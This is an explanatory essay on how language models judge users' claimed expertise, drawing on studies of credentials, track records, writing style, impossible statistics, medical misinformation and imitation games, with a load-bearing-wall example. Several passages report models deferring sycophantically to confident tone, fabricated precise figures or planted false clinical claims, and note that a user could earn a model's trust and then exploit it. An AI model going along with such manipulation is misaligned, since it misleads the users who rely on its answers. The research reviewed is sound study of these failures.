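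These results seem to conflict with those of Batra and colleagues, whose models did mark down a source with a "poor" record. A model given the word "poor" doesn't have to work out what a figure like 5% implies. Size may also matter, since Guo and colleagues' models had about 2 billion parameters and Batra and colleagues' had 8 to 10 billion. Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models behave the same way.

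### Records a model is told about

The models in these experiments read a log, a label or a percentage rather than observing a forecaster's successes and failures. Such evidence is also a claim that somebody could have made up, and a chatbot can invent a detailed log of twenty walls in seconds.

Suppose a user supplies a log showing 18 correct assessments out of 20, and the model assigns a 0.3 probability to the log being genuine. If everyone who invents a log is guessing about the wall, the model's probability that the wall carries no load rises only from 0.20 to 0.28, the same increase as for an unverified title with the same chance of being true.

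One advantage of a log over a title is that it contains specific details. A model with a search tool could look for building permits at some of the addresses, or check that a forecast was published before the event. The model should choose which entries to check, since a speaker who chooses them will pick the successes.

### Records a model sees for itself

In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) let models build a record of another player's reliability from outcomes. A model had to judge which of two urns a coloured chip came from. The other player drew a chip from the same urn and reported its colour, truthfully 80% of the time. The researchers did not tell the model this rate, which it had to estimate in each of twelve rounds. In the main version, they scored the estimate with a Brier-type rule and then revealed the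 player's chip.

GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly began by rating the player's reliability at exactly 0.5, where a report carries no information. By the end they rated it between 0.74 and 0.80. Laplace's rule gives 0.76 for the 9.6 truthful reports expected in twelve rounds. Claude Opus 5 started with more trust and adjusted it as the evidence came in.

By contrast, Luna at its lower reasoning setting stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds when its estimates were scored but the truth was not revealed. The scoring gave it a reason for caution but no evidence about the player.

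The record also replaced judgments based on who the player was. In one-round games, where no record existed, Luna at its higher reasoning setting treated reports as worthless 46% of the time when the prompt described the player as Black and 9% of the time when it described the player as white. After repeated rounds with the truth revealed, the difference in trust between players described as Black and as white fell below 0.02 in four of the five configurations that Arnold and colleagues tested.

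### What memory would change

An ordinary conversation about removing a wall ends long before anyone can tell whether the user was right, and few homeowners remove enough walls to build a track record. A model that remembered earlier conversations could collect a record over months, particularly for a contractor who used it on every job. Guan cites research showing that models can base trust on a history of past exchanges.

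How the memory stores that history would matter. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open models 64 coin tosses, either written out in full or summarised as a count of heads and tails, then added sixteen new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. A model that weighed the evidence correctly would treat the old tosses as 64 observations in both cases. These models treated the full record as if it contained between 20 and 53 tosses, and the summary as between 9 and 151.

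The problem largely disappeared in three of the models when they wrote out their reasoning and the counts before answering. The summary and the full record were then each worth between 58 and 67 tosses. Among newer commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms close to the correct weight, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55 to 73% of the weight of the full record. Li and colleagues did not test memory systems, but their results suggest that a stored note should contain the counts and that the model should calculate with them. A note that a user is "usually right about walls" does not show whether the user was right three times or three hundred times.

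Even with memory, most of the outcomes a model recorded would still come from the user, who may report the walls that were removed safely but not the ceiling that cracked. Colleagues may share an account, so the record would need to distinguish between them. It should also include the subject of each success, so that twenty correct answers on plumbing don't count as twenty on load-bearing walls.

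Someone who knows that the model keeps a record of people's accuracy could also earn its trust with correct answers on small matters, then exploit that trust with one lie. Even without such a plan, a record only shows how a person behaved under past incentives. A contractor who was right about 18 walls may mislead the model about the next one if an honest answer would lose them the job.

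## Judging by arguments and by expert manner

Few people who ask a chatbot about a wall have a track record it can look at. But many give reasons, and a listener can judge both the reasons and how the speaker handles them. Goldman treats these as two separate ways an argument can give a listener grounds to trust the speaker.

### Following an argument and watching the arguer

Goldman calls the first route direct argumentative justification. The listener comes to accept the premises and sees that they support the conclusion, so the speaker's expertise hardly matters. Suppose an engineer points out that the floor joists run parallel to the wall and rest on other walls at both ends. A homeowner who knows what joists do can lift a floorboard to check, and then conclude that the wall isn't holding up the floor.

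Novices can seldom judge an expert's argument directly. Many of the premises are esoteric, and even a novice who accepts them may be unable to tell how strongly they support the conclusion. Novices also don't know most of the objections a specialist would raise, or the replies to them.

In the second route, indirect argumentative justification, the listener infers from the way someone argues that they have more expertise than their opponent, and that their conclusion is therefore more likely to be true. The main sign Goldman has in mind is dialectical superiority. Suppose two engineers disagree about the wall, and the first rebuts all of the second's evidence while the second has no reply to the first's. The homeowner can't judge the rebuttals but can see which engineer fails to reply. Superior knowledge would explain the first engineer's advantage, so Goldman counts it as a reasonable but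 inconclusive sign of expertise.

A speaker may seem to win a debate for reasons other than expertise. A novice can only count what look like rebuttals, so a well-coached speaker with no real answers may seem to do better than an honest expert who concedes a fair objection. Goldman gives quick, smooth replies much less weight than rebuttals, since speaking that way takes only practice.

A language model can take the direct route more often than Goldman's novice can. Its training covers the vocabulary and many of the standard objections, and it can usually follow the steps of an argument about joists. But it can't look under the floorboards, so it can't check the premises about this particular house. The indirect route is harder to use with a single user, because there is no opponent to challenge the user unless the model raises the objections itself.

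### When expert manner costs nothing

Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned in 1998 that demeanour is an especially poor guide to expertise where people can sell demeanour itself at a high price. There was such a market among the sophists of ancient Greece, and there is one in modern legal systems where each side hires its own witnesses.

Sounding like an expert used to take money or practice, but now anyone can ask a chatbot to rewrite "the wall is fine" as a structural engineer's report. In the earlier example, 50 of the 95 people who said they were structural engineers really were. Suppose 40 of the 50 engineers write in a convincing professional style, but only 5 of the 45 pretenders do. Among people who write this way, g, the chance that the speaker is genuine, is 40 out of 45, or 0.89, and their word raises the model's belief that the wall carries no load from 0.20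 to 0.52. If chatbots let 36 of the pretenders write equally well, g is 40 out of 76, or 0.53, the same as before the model considered style. Their word then raises the belief only to 0.35.

Chatbot prose has habits of its own. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative essays by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four language models. Compared with the experts' essays, the models' essays contained twice as many expressions of uncertainty that pointed to no particular gap in the evidence, and used groups of three parallel phrases nearly twice as often. But all the models worked from one template that asked for a 1,500-word essay, and a request for a terse site report would probably produce different habits. A real engineer may also use a chatbot to write.

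### Impossible statistics in a workplace thread

A model that reads several sources has to decide how much weight to give each one. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models do this by checking the evidence or by noticing how rigorous it looks. They ran more than a million trials with six models.

Each trial showed a model a workplace chat in which four sources gave figures for the same quantity, then asked for a single estimate. In one scenario, an investment firm wanted to know what share of a company's customers stay with it. The chat contained figures from a senior partner, a bank, an executive at another business that worked with the company, and the investment firm's own analyst. The other scenarios concerned the returns on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease. The researchers wrote the analyst's message in six ways:

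- a bare figure;
- the figure with a plausible method, such as a model built on 18 months of records from 2,400 accounts;
- the same method with valid statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval from 72% to 78%;
- the same method with impossible statistics, such as an interval from 74.97% to 75.03%;
- technical jargon from a procedure that doesn't suit the question;
- the same jargon with a statistic describing how well the procedure fits the data.

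A confidence interval shows how precisely a sample estimates a quantity. For a share p measured on n accounts, a standard 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of the estimate. With p at 0.75 and n at 2,400, that is 1.7 percentage points. The analyst's impossible interval extends 0.03 points, which would require a sample of about eight million accounts.

To measure the analyst's influence, Pradhan and Goley calculated:

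index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

The index is 0 if the model ignores the analyst and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. In one trial, the analyst said 49% and the other three sources averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed the very narrow interval and wrote "Something seems off", but still gave the analyst significant weight and estimated 52 to 55%, which is an index between 0.82 and 0.91.

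This table gives the average index when nobody in the thread agreed with the analyst:

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Much of this influence came from the description of the method, and it is reasonable to give weight to a sound method. The statistics added some influence too, but impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones, when they should have added none.

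When Pradhan and Goley asked which source was most credible, without requesting an estimate, the models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76 to 100% of the time and the analyst who gave a bare figure 7 to 36% of the time. So they weren't simply moving towards a precise number.

Jargon that didn't fit the question moved the models' estimates hardly any further than a figure alone did. To move them much further, a message had to read like a proper account of how someone had studied that question.

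### Did the models know better?

Pradhan and Goley also gave each model the analyst's claim by itself and asked for a statistical review. All six models identified the fault in the impossibly narrow interval at least 95% of the time, but the request also led them to criticise every valid claim.

The faults in the other scenarios were harder to see. The advertising analyst reported a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment on 14 regions. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the campaign had no effect. There are only 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the test the analyst described can't give a p-value below about 0.0003. The disease analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between virus levels in wastewater and clinical data, but both measurements are too noisy for the correlation to exceed about 0.75.

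The next table averages the six models' results for each scenario. The last three columns show the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, across every arrangement of who agreed with whom. If the models weighted all four sources equally, the analyst's share would be 25%.

| Scenario | Fault identified when shown alone | Method only | Method with valid statistics | Method with impossible statistics |
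|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 99% | 42% | 60% | 47% |
| Advertising returns | 8% | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Disease prevalence | 78% | 65% | 74% | 79% |

Pradhan and Goley describe models as having an ability that they don't use when other sources are present. The retention figures only partly support this. The impossible interval raised the analyst's share by 5 points and the valid one by 18, so the models discounted most of the impossible interval's effect. For Opus and Sonnet, adding the impossible interval raised the share no further than the method description alone. In the advertising scenario, the models rarely recognised the fault even when they were looking for one, so they had little knowledge to leave unused.

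The prevalence scenario is the best evidence for their account. Five of the six models identified the fault at least 75% of the time when they saw the claim alone, yet the analyst influenced all six more with the impossible correlation of 0.97 than with the valid one of 0.71. The higher correlation looks like stronger evidence to a reader who doesn't check whether it is possible.

The models often endorsed the analyst even after questioning a figure. In the retention scenario, the three Claude models questioned the impossible interval in 15 to 29% of their written reasoning. When they did, Haiku still endorsed the analyst 77% of the time, Opus 65% and Sonnet 48%. In the other two scenarios, they questioned the statistics at most 6% of the time and still endorsed the analyst in 84 to 96% of those cases. Prompts to check the statistics reduced some models' trust in the impossible ones, but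 also in valid ones.

### How models represent a method and its numbers

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on the internal states of Qwen and OLMo to see what the models represented about the analyst's message. One probe learned to distinguish a suitable method from out-of-place jargon, and another learned to distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones. They tested each probe on a different scenario from the one it was trained on, because a probe that had learned only the words of its training scenario would fail on another.

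Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The method probe scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, while the statistics probe scored 0.52 and 0.56. Both models therefore have a representation of wording that sounds like a proper method, and this representation carries over from customer retention to disease. The probes detected no such representation of whether the numbers are possible.

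When the models were given the claim alone, statistics probes could separate valid from impossible numbers in a new scenario, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. But probes trained on the prevalence scenario and tested on either of the others, or the reverse, often got the order backwards, marking valid statistics as impossible. Pradhan and Goley count a reversed ranking as a success because the models' internal states for valid and impossible statistics are still distinct. A signal that reverses between scenarios can't be a general signal for wrong numbers, so the models seem to represent each fault differently even when given the claim alone.

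The comparison between the probes is also a little uneven, because the two kinds of method description differed in nearly every word, while the prevalence statistics differed by two characters. Pradhan and Goley also applied the probes just after the models' written reasoning, where the statistics probe still did little better than guessing. They concede that a trace of the fault might remain in a form their probes couldn't detect.

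Another experiment showed that Qwen's internal representation of the wording affects its estimate. The researchers scrambled the model's representation of the analyst's message, then restored it one layer at a time and measured how much of the original estimate returned. The wording strongly affected the estimate when the analyst stood alone, but hardly at all when most other sources agreed. Valid and impossible statistics gave nearly identical results.

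Pradhan and Goley suggest that training explains this. In published text, the vocabulary of careful analysis usually accompanies good work, so a model can learn to use it as a shortcut for judging quality. Published statistics are nearly always consistent, so a model has few inconsistent ones to learn from. They did not test this explanation directly.

Models also rely on surface cues when the task is to spot misplaced authority. In *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), trained annotators searched 50 news articles for passages that use a credential in place of evidence, and found them in 19 articles. Six leading models reported them in 30 on average. The models often marked a passage because it quoted an expert, without accounting for whether the article supplied evidence elsewhere. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, so 19 is a rough figure, but the models' errors were mostly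 false positives.

### Formal language, confidence and credentials

Someone pretending to be an expert can claim a credential, write formally, or do both. In *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026) separately varied users' stated credentials and writing style in questions that invite common misconceptions. They tested open models in English and in several regional varieties of Spanish and Portuguese. Some models deferred more to a sophisticated tone than to a claim of expertise.

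That result may reflect the weakness of self-declared titles as much as the strength of style, since Wang and colleagues found that a user's stated level of expertise made hardly any difference. Maraia and colleagues also found that deference varied significantly between regional varieties of the same language. The same claim, put equally formally, may therefore persuade a model more in one country's Spanish than in another's.

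Sounding confident is another easy way to gain influence. *SWAY* (2026) varied how strongly users committed to a claim and found that models generally agreed more as the commitment grew. The effect was most consistent when users phrased the claim as an instruction. On one set of questions, Llama's score on the paper's index of sycophancy rose from 0.28 for tentative instructions to 1.83 for firm ones. When users phrased the claim as a question, the score stayed close to zero however strongly they worded it.

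### False claims in clinical notes

In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues measured how often 20 models accepted false medical claims. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes how two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. The researchers also collected 140 examples of misinformation from public forums and had physicians check a third set of simulated cases. In the basic prompt, they asked the models to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated.

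HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that the language models tested accepted false claims 46.1% of the time in hospital notes and 8.9% of the time in forum posts. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary guidance. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Eyal Klang, a senior author of the study, concludes that whether these models accept a claim depends more on how it is written than on whether it is correct.

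The comparison doesn't establish that, because the notes and the posts contained different claims. Science-Based Medicine wrongly describes them as the same claims in two styles. Models have probably read rebuttals of popular health myths during training, whereas the notes contained recommendations that physicians had made up for the study. Each made-up recommendation also appeared among genuine ones. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to put the same claim in both a discharge note and a forum post.

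A model also has good reason to trust a discharge note more than a forum post, since most recommendations in real discharge notes are sound. But it gets no credit for that trust on a test in which every item contains a false claim.

Explicit appeals to authority made much less difference than the type of document. Adding an endorsement from a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience to the prompt raised acceptance only from 32% to 35% across all the material, according to Science-Based Medicine. Larger models generally did better. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted fewer than 25%.

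### Invented market data

Evidence can look expert even when no expert produced it. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models to advise a client who wanted to know whether an asset's price would be higher on a given future date. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict this. Aggarwal counts declining as the right choice because the direction of a price over a few weeks is close to a coin toss.

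The models answered 24.5% of the time when they saw only a few market figures, and 37.6% of the time when they saw a full professional panel of technical indicators. When Aggarwal replaced every number on the panel with a false one, they answered 36.8% of the time, so the false panel raised their answer rate almost as much as the real one.

The invented numbers came from the same asset on a different date and were adjusted to agree with one another. No model could have detected the substitution, so it was reasonable to treat the two panels alike. The mistake was to take either panel as a reason to think an unpredictable question could be answered.

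The answers were usually cautious. In a related run, the models answered 54% of questions that came with a full panel, but they gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50% in only 7.5% of cases. Those forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

The averages also combine very different models. Three Claude models answered 1.4% of the time when given the few figures and 40.3% of the time when given either full panel. Four models never answered, although one of them produced mostly unreadable output. Three others nearly always answered, regardless of what they were given, and the remaining two responded weakly to the panel.

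In a test on cryptocurrencies with seven models, the share of questions answered rose with the number of indicators, from zero with none to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50% with seven. Similarly, a model might be more likely to answer a message about the wall that gave seven measurements of the room than one that gave two, even if none of the measurements showed what rests on the wall.

### Which markers are hard to fake

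A sign of expertise is useful to the extent that pretenders can't produce it as easily as experts. The table lists six such signs, roughly from easiest to hardest to fake:

| Marker | What a pretender needs | What a model can check |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Nothing | Whether the reasons justify it |
| Vocabulary | One request to a chatbot | Whether the terms fit the question |
| Precision | Some invented figures | Whether the stated measurements could be that exact |
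| Stated method | A published report to imitate | Whether the method suits the question, and whether anyone can confirm its details |
| Internal consistency | Figures and details that all fit together | The arithmetic, and whether one statement rules out another |
| Answered objections | Knowing which objections matter in this case | Whether each answer meets its objection |

The order of the six markers is a judgment, and chatbots have made all of them easier to produce. A chatbot can suggest likely objections and draft replies to them. It is less able to supply true facts about a house it has never seen, so the last two markers are most informative when someone can check the details in person.

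In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, precision and a stated method gave the analyst a lot of influence, while inconsistency between the method and the numbers often reduced that influence only slightly. This is nearly the opposite of how a model should weigh them. A model should give a stated method some credit, but less when it can't confirm that anyone carried it out. It should give precise figures credit only after checking that they are possible.

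### Two versions of the engineer's message

Suppose the user with the wall, whose house has another wall directly above this one, writes:

> I am a structural engineer with twenty years' practice. I have assessed the load path and lateral stability and can confirm categorically that the wall is non-structural, with a utilisation of 0.0%.

This message uses technical vocabulary, sounds confident and includes a precise number. It mentions an assessment but doesn't say what the user looked at, and it gives no premise about the house that the model could use. If pretenders can write such messages as easily as engineers can, g stays at 0.53 and the model's belief that the wall carries no load rises to 0.35, the same as for the bare claim.

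A stronger version might read:

> I lifted a board upstairs. The joists run parallel to this wall and rest on the front and back walls. The wall above is a light partition standing on a doubled joist, not on the wall below. The roof trusses rest only on the outside walls. I haven't opened the ceiling at the hall end, so someone needs to check there for a post before cutting.

Here the model can take Goldman's direct route and judge the argument itself. If the joists and trusses rest on other walls and the partition has its own support, this wall has no obvious load to carry. The user answers the main objection, the wall upstairs, before anyone raises it, and admits what they haven't inspected. The homeowner could photograph most of what the user describes.

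The model still has to judge how likely it is that the user really saw these things. Suppose it would put the probability that the wall carries no load at 0.95 if the observations were true, and leave it at 0.20 if the user had made them up. If both cases are equally likely, the probability is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.58. That is almost as high as the 0.59 the model would assign if a verified engineer said the wall carries no load without explaining why. If photographs of the joists, the partition and the trusses raised the chance that the observations are true to 0.9, the probability would be 0.88, whether or not the user had ever practised engineering.

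Details can also count against the conclusion. Suppose the message said instead that the joists cross above the wall at right angles, are 150 millimetres deep, and run eight metres from front to back with no other support. Ordinary floor joists of that depth can span only about three metres, so this description, like the impossible confidence interval, is inconsistent. A model that only noticed the precise figures would trust the user more, but one that checked them would conclude that something must be holding the joists up along the way, most likely the wall.

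## Testing a claimed expert by asking questions

A model can ask the user questions instead of judging a message on its own. Goldman traces the novice/expert problem to Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, in which Socrates doubts that someone who is not a doctor could expose a false doctor by questioning him.

### Whether only a doctor can examine a doctor

Critias, who is debating with Socrates, has defined temperance as a knowledge of knowledge, which would let people see what they and others do and don't know. Socrates objects in four steps:

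1. Every body of knowledge has its own subject, and the subject of medicine is health and disease.
2. An examiner must therefore test a supposed doctor on health and disease, by seeing whether what the person says is true and what the person does is correct.
3. Only someone with medical knowledge can judge that.
4. So only a doctor can examine a doctor. Someone who knew only about knowledge might notice that the other person knew something, but not what it was.

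Critias has already shown how easy the pretence is. Earlier in the dialogue he told the young Charmides that Socrates was a doctor.

The fourth step relies on the unstated premise that everyone with medical knowledge is a doctor. That premise is false for a language model, which knows a lot of medicine but has never treated a patient. The model can judge much of what a supposed doctor says. Socrates himself later suggests that a person who understood knowledge might be better at testing others in subjects the tester had also learned.

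The second step is harder because it requires testing both what people say and what they can do, and a model in a conversation usually sees only what they say. How much the model misses depends on whether people can learn to talk like experts without being able to do what experts do.

### Talking about the work and doing it

Sociologists have studied this question by experiment. Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015). Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about the work the way those who do it talk, which outsiders can acquire by spending a long time with them. Managers of technical projects often have it, as do sports coaches who never played the sport.

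Collins and Evans conjecture that someone who has only talked with practitioners could, in principle, match them in any test that uses language alone. They accept that this may be wrong. The conjecture is hard to test because a person who fails may not have had enough contact with practitioners, and a person who passes may have gained some practical experience.

Their main method is the Imitation Game, adapted from the party game behind Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge with the relevant expertise sends written questions to two hidden people, one who shares the expertise and one who is pretending to, and tries to identify the pretender. In one version, blind people passed as sighted much more successfully than sighted people passed as blind. Blind people spend their lives hearing sighted people talk, but most sighted people seldom hear blind people describe what their lives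 are like.

Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, replaced the judge's questions with a fixed task. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a road at traffic lights, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges decided whether each description was genuine. The researchers measured performance with d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as judges separate the genuine from the fake. The table gives the results for descriptions of crossing the road blind, with the percentage of correct decisions each d′ would imply for a judge with no leaning towards either answer:

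| Judges | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.94 | 68% |
| Sighted specialists who train blind people to get around | 0.68 | 63% |
| Sighted people with little contact with blind people | 0.44 | 59% |

Even the best judges would be wrong about a third of the time, but they could not ask follow-up questions. The gap between the specialists and the other sighted judges may be due to chance.

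One blind person described feeling around for the crossing button, which is rarely in the same place twice, and waving a hand to warn turning drivers before stepping out. A sighted pretender mentioned listening for traffic and the beeping signal, which anyone might think of. But the genuine accounts were nearly twice as long, so some judges may have responded to length.

### A sociologist among physicists

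Harry Collins also played the game himself. He had spent about a decade in close contact with physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in spacetime, but he could not do their calculations or help build their detectors. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two tests. In the first, a physicist asked Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist seven technical questions. Nine more physicists in the field then read the answers. Seven of them could not tell which answers were Collins's, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

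The rules of the test helped the sociologist. According to *Expertise revisited I*, the rules banned mathematical questions, nobody asked about personal history, and the organisers edited out obvious signs of style. The reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* objected that one mathematical problem would have exposed him, and that mathematics is central even to experimental physics. A calculation would be a much weaker test of a chatbot's user today, because another chatbot could do it for them.

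By 2015 Collins was attending only about one of the physicists' meetings a year, and he took a second test to see how far his knowledge had faded. He and eight other people answered eight new questions. Markers gave each answer between 1 and 4 points, for a total between 8 and 32. The table shows average totals from three of the groups that marked the answers:

| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from Collins | Marks from social scientists new to the subject |
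|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 20 |
| Three physicists and astronomers from other specialties | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 11 | 19 |

Collins scored nearly as well as the specialists, while other scientists from the specialists' department did little better than the social scientists. The numbers are small and Collins is an unusual case, but he shows that a person can speak a field's language fluently without being able to do its work.

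The marking bears more directly on Socrates' argument. The social scientists new to the subject gave everyone similar marks. Two physicists from other specialties gave the gravitational-wave physicists an average of 22 and everyone else, including Collins, an average of 18, and one of them could hardly separate the groups. Collins's own marks separated the specialists from the outsiders at least as sharply as the specialists' marks did. An examiner therefore seems to need knowledge of the particular field, but not the ability to practise in it.

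Interactional expertise may be enough when a model needs only an accurate answer about a wall. Someone who had discussed houses with structural engineers for ten years could probably give a sound opinion on whether it carries a load. The difference between interactional and practical expertise matters more if the user also plans to choose the replacement beam and prop up the ceiling.

### Four questions for the engineer

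Suppose the user has written only that they are a structural engineer and that the wall carries no load. The model could ask four questions:

| Question | What a good answer might include | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| How did you work that out? | The direction of the joists, what they rest on, and where the roof's weight goes | The user can connect the conclusion to facts that someone else can check |
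| When would that reasoning give the wrong answer? | A post hidden inside the wall, which can carry a heavy load even when the joists run parallel to the wall | The user understands why the rule works and where it stops working |
| What do you look for on site that guides leave out? | Signs that the floor above has sagged onto the wall, so that a partition built to carry nothing now holds something up | The user has probably inspected real houses, or listened to people who have |
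| What would change your mind? | A foundation under the wall, since builders seldom dig one for a light partition | The user's confidence depends on evidence, and the homeowner knows what to check |

"Long experience" is a poor answer to the first question, and "nothing" is a poor answer to the last. The second question helps expose someone who has memorised a rule, because rules rarely come with their exceptions. The third is the closest a conversation can get to Socrates' test of deeds, but a detail that guides leave out may also be missing from the model's training text. In that case, the model can only assess whether the detail makes physical sense and whether the homeowner could confirm it.

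The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton set out a more general list in *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997). He treats "an expert says so" as a reasonable but provisional argument, which stands until someone raises a critical question that has no good answer. There are six such questions, given here for the wall:

- Expertise: how credible is this person as an expert?
- Field: is their expertise in structures, or in something else, such as wiring?
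- Opinion: what exactly did they say about the wall?
- Trustworthiness: are they personally reliable?
- Consistency: do other experts agree?
- Backup evidence: what evidence supports their opinion?

Walton's questions are about the expert, so a model could answer some of them by checking a register or getting a second opinion. The four questions in the table are for the expert to answer, and are mostly meant to get backup evidence. None of Goldman's five sources of evidence corresponds to Walton's question about the opinion itself. That question matters most when a user reports someone else's view, as with the brother-in-law's opinion of the wall.

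### How well models judge what a user knows

Models are bad at judging a user's expertise without asking questions. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro place users on a five-level scale from novice to expert. Without follow-up questions, the models were right 16 to 22% of the time, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The same question can come from a novice or an expert, and a novice can paste in a question full of jargon.

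Asking users questions helped a great deal. Cao and Huang built a system that chose questions about what the user knew and how they reasoned. It asked an average of only 1.2 questions per conversation, and its accuracy was 77 to 87% with users simulated by another model and 56 to 77% with human participants.

This success does not show that the system could catch a pretender. The researchers assigned the human participants a level of expertise to play and gave them a list of the concepts someone at that level should know. A participant who played an expert from the list was doing much the same as a pretender with a chatbot open in another window, and the researchers counted it as correct when the system classified that participant as an expert.

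Models also struggle to judge expertise from longer conversations if nobody designed the questions to reveal it. *RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2025) collected 515 conversations in which people tried to identify a hidden product, such as a bicycle or a camera, by talking to a shopping assistant. Each person also took a factual test, and the researchers classed the bottom fifth of scorers as novices, the top fifth as experts and the rest as intermediate. GPT-4.1 mini and Llama-3.3-70B, both now old, put people in the correct group 21 to 49% of the time. Always answering "intermediate" would probably have done better, since that group should have contained about three-fifths of the participants.

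The models had real differences to find, since the high scorers mentioned an average of 9.0 specific product features per conversation and the low scorers mentioned 6.8. But the high scorers also wrote longer messages, and Kostric and colleagues warn that talkativeness and command of the language can be mistaken for knowledge.

In the game, self-described experts found the hidden product less often (36% of the time) than self-described novices (44%). Nobody had a reason to lie, so many of the self-described experts were probably mistaken about their own expertise.

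That result also makes the errors reported in *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026) harder to interpret. Seven models estimated employees' knowledge from 27,188 workplace messages, with average errors of 21 to 33 points on a 100-point scale. These errors were measured against the employees' own ratings, so some of them may have been the employees' rather than the models'. Beyond a small minimum, more messages from a person did not consistently improve the estimates, which is another reason to ask a well-chosen question instead of reading more text.

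### When the examiner doesn't know the answer

A question tests a user's expertise only if the model can recognise a good reply. In *LivingArena* (2026), a contest in which models quiz each other, a model loses points if it sets a question without supplying a correct answer and a way to verify it.

Out-of-date knowledge can make an examiner reject a correct answer. One question in Collins's second test asked why a future detector would be underground. Collins thought the main reason was to escape small changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air. Specialists had believed that ten years earlier, but by 2015 they were more concerned about tiny seismic ripples in the ground, so Collins thought all the physicists had got the question wrong. A model trained on old text could likewise reject a correct answer from an engineer who mentions a recent change in building practice.

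Some of what specialists know may never reach the training text. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper claiming that gravitational waves he had reported years before coincided with bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists about the paper and found that none had read it. They had stopped trusting Weber's results, and they knew from talking to one another that their colleagues had too. The paper looks respectable, and in 2015 it passed the automatic screening of the main physics preprint server.

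*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) argues that models lack this kind of judgment because they take no part in specialists' conversations. The researchers told several models that a detector called LIGO had found a black hole of 1,000 solar masses circling a neutron star of 10, and asked them to write up the discovery for a journal. Only one or two noticed that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that the system's signal would be too low in frequency for LIGO to have identified it.

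A user who claimed this discovery would have fooled most of those models. But the experiment is weak evidence that they failed because they lacked access to specialists' conversations, since the limit on a neutron star's mass is in textbooks. The researchers also asked the models to write the paper, not to check the claim, so a model may have left out a fault it would have identified if asked.

In their main demonstration, Collins and colleagues built two chatbots on ChatGPT 5.1, one for gravitational waves and one for the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. They gave each chatbot ten papers from viXra, a website for physics outside the mainstream, and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. One answer was that the constant follows from the way spheres pack together, a connection that physicists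 regard as a numerical coincidence. Two physicists on the team scored these chatbots' answers between 0 and 2 out of 10, and ordinary ChatGPT 5.1's answers to the same questions between 6 and 10.

The team's other members said they could not have told the good answers from the bad without the physicists' help. This is surprising for gravitational waves, because Collins himself was one of those members. The team did not test other readers. The ordinary model's marks also show that it could follow the mainstream view when nobody told it otherwise. The greater danger is that an examining model might mark down a real physicist for disagreeing with documents like these, if someone has supplied them as trusted references.

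### Borrowed answers and honest users who fail

Collins needed about ten years of conversation to become fluent in gravitational-wave physics, but a pretender can now paste a model's question into another model and return a fluent answer in seconds.

Suppose that 40 of the 50 engineers in the earlier example and 9 of the 45 pretenders answer the four questions well. Among those who answer well, g is 40 out of 49, or 0.82, and the model's belief that the wall carries no load rises from 0.35 with the bare claim to 0.48. If 36 of the pretenders do well by borrowing answers, good answers are no longer evidence of expertise, just as a professional style isn't once chatbots can supply it.

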